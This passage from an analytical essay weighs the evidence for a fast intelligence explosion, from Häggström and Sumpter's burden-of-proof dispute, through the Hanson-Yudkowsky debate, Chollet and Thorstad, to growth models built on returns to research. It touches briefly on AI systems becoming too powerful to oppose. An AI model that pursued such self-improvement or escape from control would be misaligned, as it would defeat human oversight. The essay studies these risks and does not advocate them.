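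Readers of that list discussed what evidence would help. One said that a forecast decades ahead with no clear milestones amounted to a wild guess. Another offered milestones, including programs that prove theorems, understand questions in ordinary language and fix bugs automatically. AI systems now do all of these things. But a third reader had objected that the first self-improving AI might manage without language and add it later, so a lack of progress on language would be poor evidence that such an AI was far off. If so, the language milestone is a weak test of the theory. The milestones were also signs of capable AI, which could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

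### Vulgopopperianism and the burden of proof

During the 2013 exchange, Sumpter told Häggström that the burden was on him to produce the data, and Häggström agreed. In a 2017 blog post, Häggström attacked a different use of the burden of proof, which he called vulgopopperianism. Popper had drawn attention to an asymmetry between certain hypotheses. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Häggström defines a vulgopopperian as someone who knows some Popper, is fond of this asymmetry, and claims to find it wherever he prefers one hypothesis to another. Such a person then demands conclusive proof from the other side and takes his own hypothesis to be correct until they provide it.

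The post grew out of a seminar in May 2016 called "AI dangers: imagined and real". Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, used much of it to criticise *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As far as Häggström could tell, all three agreed that intelligence comes from physical processes and that evolution had not reached its upper limit. They disagreed about whether humans could build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability in general, within a century or so. Häggström reduced the disagreement to two hypotheses:

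- **H1:** superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

By Häggström's account, Lappin and Dubhashi treated superintelligence as the black swan, so H1 would stand until somebody built one. They dismissed the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its computational structure to faster hardware, but they rejected this after mentioning just one potential complication.

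Häggström then imagined a sceptic with the opposite preference. The sceptic says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that no algorithm could find a design for it except by blind search through a hopelessly large number of candidates. Until someone demonstrates the obstacle, the sceptic accepts H2 and calls H1 a mere logical possibility. Häggström did not endorse this view, but used it to show that the same rule leads to opposite conclusions depending on who applies it, so we cannot use it to decide which hypothesis is true.

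Some critics rely on such a rule openly. In a 2013 Econlib post, an economist gave two reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion: even very intelligent people who study intelligence do not seem to become more intelligent, and self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. He described his fallback as "I'll believe it when I see it." Defenders have to answer the two reasons, because they are evidence. The fallback adds no further evidence, and in a fast takeoff anyone who followed it would remain unconvinced until there was little time to act.

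Debunking Denialism insists that the burden of proof lies on the proponent and that it never shifts just because a claim has not been completely disproved. That is true, but Häggström was not arguing that an explosion is likely because nobody has disproved it. He had told Emil in 2013 that there may be a large middle ground between "X has not been established" and "there is no reason to take the possibility of X seriously". Bayes' theorem allows for this middle ground because it does not accept either hypothesis by default.

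A Facebook exchange showed what a fair dismissal would need. Somebody asked whether H2 deserved attention even at a low probability, given the stakes. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he and Lappin did not consider the chance of a black hole at CERN destroying the world either. Häggström replied that the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given strong arguments for why that chance is small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. Giddings and Mangano had pointed out that dense stars have survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays. They had found data relevant to a far-fetched fear, as Sumpter recommends.

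Dubhashi asked whether people must work out the probability of every crazy scenario before calling something else more pressing. Nobody could do that, and a threshold like the one Sumpter sets for funding is a sensible way to ration attention. But leaving a scenario unexamined does not show that it is improbable.

Häggström was less convincing in the comments. Dubhashi had written elsewhere that simple arguments about self-improving AI reflected no understanding of the current state of the technology. Häggström answered that these arguments were about what might follow a breakthrough, possibly in the distant future. A commenter called ctail replied that recent developments in AI were then irrelevant to the discussion. Häggström rejected this, but it is a real difficulty. If the AI of 2017 could not be evidence against the argument because the breakthrough had yet to come, its successes could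 not be evidence for the argument either, and Sumpter's complaint still applies.

### Whether the symmetry extends to a fast explosion

H1 and H2 are about whether humans can build a superintelligence by 2100. H2 would be true even if they did it through eighty years of ordinary research, or by copying brains. A fast explosion this century requires H2 to be true and AI's own contribution to carry it from roughly human ability to far beyond within months. It therefore cannot be more likely than H2, and is probably much less likely. Someone who gives H1 and H2 even odds, and thinks one in five of the futures where H2 is true would contain a fast explosion, should give that explosion a 10 percent probability.

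In a chapter reviewing the evidence, two defenders, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, separate the claim that human-level AI will arrive before 2100 from the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow. The existence of the human brain is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second. Some versions of the second claim also require demanding extra conditions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A takeoff could be fast without meeting this condition, since the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

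The two sides should therefore follow the same rules of evidence, but they need not start from even odds. "There will be no fast explosion" covers many different futures, including slow takeoffs and a world where AI stalls, so it is reasonable to start by giving it a probability above one half. Thorstad is right to ask defenders to support their assumptions about growth, but a sceptic who calls an explosion almost impossible has to support that claim too.

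### The cost of waiting

Another defence is that we should theorise even though the data are thin. A commenter called AlphaCeph put this to Häggström and Sumpter near the end of their exchange. Scientists disapprove of grand theories that run ahead of the data, AlphaCeph wrote, and this norm has served them well because they lost almost nothing by letting a technology take shape before working out what it would do. But if the first AI to surpass humans could quickly become too powerful for anyone to oppose, people would have to work out how to control it before building it.

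AlphaCeph said that people like Häggström wanted permission to break the norm. Häggström first thought they didn't need it, but on reflection decided they did, because people like Sumpter influence research funding. He was doing this work in his spare time, and even Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had no stable long-term funding.

It has usually made sense to see concrete problems with a technology before trying to prevent others like them. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias that reviews a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, notes that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. Tegmark accepts this norm for technology in general. Whether AI is an exception depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts decades, people can correct many of their mistakes along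 the way, and waiting does little harm.

The argument from the danger of waiting therefore depends on the disputed event being possible. It can still justify research, which is worthwhile as long as the probability of a fast takeoff is not negligible. But it would be circular as an argument that a takeoff will happen. How dangerous an explosion would be does not depend on whether one is coming, so the danger is no evidence that it will occur.

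Häggström makes the same distinction in his later writing. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with you and your two closest relatives in the back. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You refuse, although you are 99 percent sure that you would land safely. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (May 2026), he compares his warnings to fire insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down. He complains that he has more than once met professors who struggled to tell "X will happen" from "there is a risk that X happens".

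He is right about the distinction. But the taxi passenger in the story knows the risk, and an insurer can count fires. Nobody has comparable data on intelligence explosions, so the size of the risk remains hard to estimate. In the same essay, Häggström asks those who oppose halting the AI race how likely they think it is that AI progress will stall, or that making AI safe will be easy. By his own principle of symmetry, he should give a number too, but he only calls the risk of catastrophe "substantial".

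Without some idea of the probability, an appeal to the stakes can justify almost anything. A critic quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* compared the case for urgent work on AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises an enormous reward that you have almost no reason to expect. Häggström's three kinds of data give an intelligence explosion more support than the stranger's promise has, though they don't show that an explosion is likely.

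How much support the argument needs depends on what people want to do about it. In 2013 Häggström was asking for a little research money, a small enough sum to spend on a long shot. By July 2026 he wanted governments to stop the race to superintelligence as soon as possible. He argued that nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop, so we will stop either too early or too late, and too early is better. A halt would delay whatever good the technology might do, so it needs a stronger case than a research grant. But people can support a halt without thinking an explosion is likely. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one. He still finds the possibility credible enough to favour a moratorium on superintelligence.

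### Where the two men left it

The 2013 exchange ended with Häggström proposing that they agree to disagree. Both sides accepted that empirical support comes in degrees, but they still differed over how much deduction a small amount of data can justify. Häggström appealed to the importance of the question for humanity's future. That is a good reason to attempt a difficult deduction, but it does not make the result more reliable.

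Sumpter later became more willing to make forecasts. In Uppsala University's *Will AI take over the world?* (2018), he answered the title's question with "No I don't think so". He said the methods were much the same as when he was a student, and he found it hard to believe they would change in the foreseeable future. A few weeks later, in Uppsala University's *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium* (2018), he was "quite sceptical" of an AI takeover within the next century. He explained that an *E. coli* bacterium knows what food to look for, and that algorithms had not reached even that level.

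These remarks do not strictly contradict his "I don't know" of 2013, because an AI takeover is not the same as an intelligence explosion. But they are forecasts about distant events, and he offered no tested model for them. He was partly right about methods, because the neural networks behind today's AI are an old idea, but he did not foresee how much they would achieve. By mid-2026, AI was writing a substantial share of the code at leading AI companies.

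Häggström has changed his mind about timing. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* (November 2025), he wrote that he had long thought the crucial transition was probably at least decades away. His estimates began to shrink around 2019, and in early 2023, after coming into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, he started to take seriously the idea that it might be only years away. He described the AI chapter of his 2016 book as very much out of date. Sumpter's loop requires this sort of revision, although this one concerned when AI would transform the world and did not address how fast AI would improve itself.

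Häggström defended the growth claim in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (July 2026), writing that researchers such as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had refined the mathematical models of self-improvement and grounded them "more firmly in empirical evidence". He also cited the share of coding done by AI as a sign that the feedback loop was about to gather momentum. He was now using current AI as evidence for the argument, although in 2017 he had told Dubhashi that it was not about the AI of the day.

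## Whether past experience can be carried over to self-improving AI

An AI system that improves AI without human help does not yet exist, so anyone who forecasts how fast it would progress has to reason from something else. Economic history, computer chips, the progress of science and the evolution of the human brain have all served. In late 2008, five years before Sumpter's post, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing on a blog about how much such records can tell us. Their posts fill most of a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.)

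Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected AI to change the world. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system could improve itself until it was more powerful than everyone else put together. Hanson gave this a small chance, and said in a live follow-up debate in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on it. He objected mainly to how Yudkowsky had arrived at a much higher probability.

### Test near, apply far

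Hanson considered it far too easy to invent theories about things nobody knows much about. An astronomer might explain the vast empty regions of the universe by proposing a new kind of matter that fills them. Hanson would want the astronomer to find some of this matter nearby, or make some, before trusting the explanation. By the same rule, which he called "test near, apply far", a theory of self-improving AI should first prove useful on a familiar subject with plenty of data.

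Hanson considered the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team built them and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if tools that improve tools lead to runaway growth, Engelbart's team should have advanced far faster than everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

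Yudkowsky thought the speed at which a project's output becomes its input explained why Engelbart failed where human brains had succeeded. A computer mouse makes an engineer somewhat more productive, but the engineer's brain stays the same. Engelbart's story is therefore good evidence about tools for human researchers but weaker evidence about software that replaces them.

Hanson preferred to reason from economic growth, which hundreds of researchers had studied for decades. He divided the past into long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Despite his caution about theories, he projected in a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes that another jump might already be due, and that output would then double every week to month. The world economy now takes roughly fifteen years to double.

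Four jumps over 600 million years are a small sample to extrapolate from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that Hanson's figures show a trend, but asks what rule of inference lets him extend it. Hanson has also drawn different conclusions from the past jumps. In 2008 he expected the next transition to take a few years at most, but in a later post he expected it to take about a decade.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone following Hanson's rule could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas they could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So people who follow the rule can miss some of the most important events in history. But this doesn't make untested theories any more reliable. An observer who had correctly guessed that humans were coming would have been in the position of Sumpter's farmer.

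They also failed to agree on how familiar an idea has to be. Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's law if, from 1970 onwards, the researchers had themselves been programs running on the latest chips. Hanson pointed to one of his papers, which used one of the simplest standard growth models to study an economy with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and found that the workers became cheaper but never thought faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a model may contain before it stops counting as tested. Hanson replied that standard models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour, and he agreed that treating speed differently in research would be reasonable. He gave no general limit, and without one, critics can call any model untested if they dislike its conclusion. Hanson has kept to his view, and in Overcoming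 Bias' *Vet Abstractions* he describes the use of untested abstractions as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

### "What Core Argument?"

Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but that there wasn't much to it. As he understood the argument, an AI could go from insignificance to world domination in about a week, which he took to mean sixty doublings of its capability. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected it to take some years to get an AI to a critical point, followed by a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build molecular machinery.

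Hanson's main point still holds after the correction. Many parts of an economy help one another grow. For example, cheaper transport lets firms specialise more, including the firms that improve transport. Together, these feedback loops usually produce steady exponential growth. A model can predict an explosion if it includes only two things that speed each other up and leaves out whatever slows them down.

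Hanson compared this to a start-up whose models of future demand fall into two groups, one in which the company flops and one in which it makes billions. The founders ask for a million dollars, arguing that even a 0.1 percent chance of billions would justify the investment. But investors know how rarely a million-dollar investment has returned billions, and the number of models in the second group isn't evidence of how often that happens. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google do exist. Hanson said he wasn't denying that things sometimes explode. His point was that finding a model in which they do isn't much evidence that they will.

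Yudkowsky also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could go well beyond us just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

During the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff, because self-improvement would amplify every small irregularity. He would "stick to qualitative predictions". This is a very clear example of what Sumpter objected to. In 2013, Yudkowsky moved some way from this position by proposing to test the rival views against data.

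### When the process behind a trend changes

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky defends his search for underlying causes with an argument from economics. In the United States, lower unemployment had gone with higher inflation, a relationship that economists call the Phillips curve. Policymakers could seemingly get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But economists had observed this relationship while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying so that it could reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a regularity that holds under one policy may fail under another, so forecasters should model the underlying factors that stay the same,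 such as people's preferences. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued along the same line past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still took eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

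The example gives a good reason to expect faster progress than Moore's law, but it doesn't show how much faster, since even a very quick engineer has to wait for factories and experiments. Predicting the new pace requires knowing how hard each further improvement is, which nobody has observed directly. Yudkowsky has an imaginary critic ask who measures this "difficulty", and he had raised a similar problem against Hanson in 2008. Three different models fit the record of Moore's law. In one, chips improve with the passage of time, in another they improve with rising investment, and in the third they depend on researchers who think at human speed. The models make different predictions about what happens once the researchers are machines.

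Hanson's approach has experimental support. Psychologists have found that people make more accurate predictions of when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan this year's in detail. They call the first method the outside view. The difficulty with AI is choosing what to compare it with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry. A participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky saw this disagreement as a sign that nothing in the past is similar enough. He admitted that complicated causal models are also hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

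The records Yudkowsky collected follow different patterns. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its rating. Intel's spending on research and factories rose exponentially, but the computing power of its chips rose faster still. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Anyone who picks just one of these facts as the pattern for AI can reach whatever conclusion they like. Yudkowsky argued that a good model should explain all of them, since they are all true at once.

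### Two records from human evolution

Yudkowsky relied most on the evolution of the human brain, which he took as evidence that intelligence does not become rapidly harder to improve.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with only 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, evolution should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere in the body. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "software" made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He also points out that reaching human intelligence took only a fourfold increase in brain size. This counts against any theory in which every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

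The weak step is inferring how much thinking improved from the number of descendants. Evolution favors a larger brain only if it leads to more surviving offspring, and a gain in offspring may come from a large or small improvement in thinking. For example, John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child. Yudkowsky accepts that the evolutionary record is very limited evidence about the size of the return on larger brains. The record may not even show that the returns lasted. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and he concludes that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolutionary history.

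The second record is the pace of human evolution. By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a much smaller brain, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the second stretch should have taken far longer than the first. Natural selection also did not get better at improving brains during this time. If a process of constant ability made steady progress, one that became more able as it went should speed up.

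But nobody has measured how much intelligence improved in each period, and the species names are only convenient markers. Natural selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger as our ancestors came to compete more with their minds. If so, the stronger selection could hide diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s* in a population of size *N*, then

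chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*, and time to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk like this, human evolution would have slowed drastically. This is a clever use of a well-tested theory, but the advantage in the formula is again measured in offspring, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone preferred to mate with whoever seemed slightly brighter, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring.

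A forecaster must then infer from evolution how hard each stage would be for engineers. Engineers can plan ahead, which is why they make wheels easily while evolution has hardly ever produced one. Yudkowsky therefore expects each stage to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. He recognises that their advantage might be large up to *Homo erectus* but only slight from there to *Homo sapiens*.

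Hanson replied to an earlier version of this argument that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that natural selection had avoided diminishing returns. He added that if Yudkowsky really had such a result, it should be publishable, though journals would probably want more analysis. The evolutionary evidence makes it less plausible, on some theories, that self-improvement would quickly fizzle out, but it gives no figure for how much one improvement in AI would speed up the next.

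### Chollet and the progress of science

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, wrote an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In his view, civilisation had been improving itself for thousands of years, by producing books, computers and scientific methods that help it produce better ones. Yet he wrote that science advances at a roughly linear pace. Physicists did about as well between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics was moving not much faster than in 1920, and medicine had improved linearly for decades. He argued that whenever one part of such a system speeds up, other parts hold it back. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and each works on a narrower field. Chollet expected AI to become part of this process without changing its pace.

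In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science but blamed it on bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. He argued that every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a computer can copy what another has learned. Chollet had also claimed that self-improving systems in the real world never achieve exponential growth, and Yudkowsky cited world GDP as an obvious counterexample.

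Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries, whereas GDP is a sum of money, so science could progress steadily while the economy grew exponentially. GDP growth is a good answer to Chollet's general claim but a poor argument for an explosion, because an economy can grow exponentially, at 3 percent every year, without its growth rate ever rising.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, the people with the highest IQs would have solved humanity's great problems and taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between them reveal little about what another design could do. He compared Chollet's inference to concluding that humans can't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three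 days it was far better than any human, although people had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries.

AlphaGo Zero disproves any general rule that a single system cannot outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. But Go is unusually well suited to self-teaching, because a program can play enormous numbers of games and each one ends with a clear winner. Testing an idea for better AI often requires training a system, which takes time and computing power.

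Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but still had to wait for their experiments, might make progress fifty times as fast. Chollet had written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which suggests that faster brains would make little difference. These views are very far apart, and neither man derived his from data. Both made many true observations about science, economies and games, but neither had observed what happens to research when the researchers speed up.

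### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

An intelligence explosion requires growth to continue until machines are many times more intelligent than people, so Thorstad asks for evidence that it would last that long. He does not think it is enough to show that an explosion is physically possible, or to offer a few suggestive considerations in its favour. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, who differed modestly in ability but hugely in what they could design. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Even if improvements compounded then, they may not continue to.

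He expects progress to get harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process enormously and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

Thorstad then examines the case that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

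rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. An explosion needs high optimisation power while recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: engineers could streamline the first software copy of a human brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on better hardware. But he sees no reason to think such gains would continue all the way to superintelligence.

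The other two reasons are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to start improving itself rapidly. In the working-paper version of his article, Thorstad says that without further evidence these go little beyond the hypothesis itself. He is right, because both describe a leap in AI's abilities without giving someone who doubts it any reason to think it can happen. They may still help someone who cannot imagine how an explosion would begin.

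Bostrom also appeals to history, supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. If so, equal effort has produced ever larger gains, and once effort grows with the machine's intelligence, the equation gives infinite intelligence within a finite time. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

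This correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If the chips had been doing the research, and their output had risen in proportion to their transistors, they could easily have supplied eighteen times the effort. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2013 that if the difficulty of improving chips rose smoothly, and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential progress they did.

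Thorstad's stronger point is that computers' ability does not rise in proportion to their transistor counts. Those counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

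However, whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. In chess, a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by a fixed factor, so if the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Neither scale measures how much AI research a program could do, which we would need to know to forecast takeoff.

### The best replies to Thorstad

Some of the best replies are in the comments on Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter cited a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the critics who later complained about unfalsifiable stories of doom. That paper describes how growth can keep accelerating even though new ideas become harder to find. The commenter said standard growth models predict this if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad replied that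 he had never called diminishing returns decisive, but had listed them as one of five grounds for doubt and asked for an argument strong enough to overcome all five. The defender added that Thorstad was writing about machine intelligence, and that economic growth was a separate subject.

Another commenter addressed the bottlenecks. Thorstad assumes in his arithmetic that the slow tenth of the process has to stay in it, but an AI developer that runs short of data can sometimes use more computing power to generate data, or look for methods that need less of it. Whether developers can always find a workaround is an empirical question, and the commenter gave reasons for hope but no measurements.

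A third asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of the explosion itself. The question is reasonable, and it applies Sumpter's complaint to a sceptic. Thorstad partly answers it by inviting defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially along with computing power, and he says that none has yet appeared. But he mainly demands evidence that growth will last through many rounds of improvement, which nobody can observe before those rounds have happened.

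### A continuation or a new process

Economists who study past growth often treat AI as the latest in a long line of labour-saving technologies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the view of Charles Jones, a leading growth economist. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that its abilities will keep growing very rapidly, but he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since machines could become far more capable well before the rest of the economy caught up.

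Jones also wrote a paper with Christopher Tonetti that estimates how much of past growth came from automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers this a very reasonable way to study the past, but notes that a growth economist would have recognised all the basic parts of the model ten years ago. Coey doubts that the paper will change the minds of people who expect AI to behave unlike earlier machines, because its model contains nothing specific to AI.

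Established theory can also be applied to the other view. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use growth theory to examine an economy in which AI automates essentially all work. This is close to what Hanson recommended, because economists developed the theory by studying ordinary economies. The untested part is the assumption that AI will be able to do all that work.

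The eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 can support opposite conclusions about AI progress. If AI research resembles past research, with AI as one more useful tool, the rise suggests that progress will slow when companies can no longer afford to keep expanding their research teams. If AI systems instead become the researchers, each improvement adds to the team, and an eighteenfold rise over 43 years looks easy to achieve. The historical record cannot settle which view is right, because humans did the research throughout that period.

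## Whether the argument can be made into a model with measurable parts

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Häggström both thought that much depended on k, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. As with water vapour feedback in the climate, one unit eventually grows to 1/(1 − k) units if k is below 1, and without limit if k is 1 or more.

Nobody could measure k in this form because it has no agreed unit. It also leaves out time. If k is 1.1, the improvements double in size about every seven rounds, which takes a week if each round lasts a day and seven years if each lasts a year. k may also fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. Economists and AI researchers have since written models that deal with these problems, and by 2026 they had fitted several of them to data.

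### From k to a growth equation

Most of these models adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in a whole economy. Toby Ord explains the steps in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The variable A stands for the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power (compute) it needs to reach a given standard. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose about 700-fold.

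Jones's equation for the speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ is the return to added research effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The gain is less than double because some of them duplicate one another's work.
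- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only about 71 percent of their previous percentage growth.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. Now suppose that AI can do all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much compute there is to run it on, C, and on how efficiently the software uses that compute, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

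dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

A doubling of A now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both cases.)

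When AI does all the research, r is k expressed in percentages. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 percent to research effort, which eventually produces a further gain of r percent. Unlike k, r can be estimated from records. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The equation describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, while Good imagined them becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

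### Two loops that start at the same speed

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months and compute stays fixed from then on. The table shows one loop with r = 1.2 and another with r of about 0.7.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 (r ≈ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 9.1 months | 20.9 months |
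| 10th doubling | 6.4 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 20 years |

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the previous one, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the previous one, and the growth rate falls toward zero without reaching it.

Growth in the loop with r = 1.2 keeps speeding up, but the takeoff would still be slow. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would take seven and a half years, compared with ten years at a steady doubling every year. r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down, while how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. In an extreme case, λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05 also give r = 1.2, but all the doublings together would take about 145 years.

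The starting speed matters at least as much. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress ten times as fast overnight, the first doubling would take about five weeks, and the loop with r = 1.2 would run through all its doublings in 18 months. Even the loop with r = 0.7 would double A more than six times in the first year, as much growth as previously took more than six years. Finding that r is below 1 would therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration (progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in hardware or human researchers), but not a year of dangerously fast progress.

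A forecast of takeoff therefore needs more than r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also considers how fast progress would become and how far it would go before tapering off. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### Estimates of r

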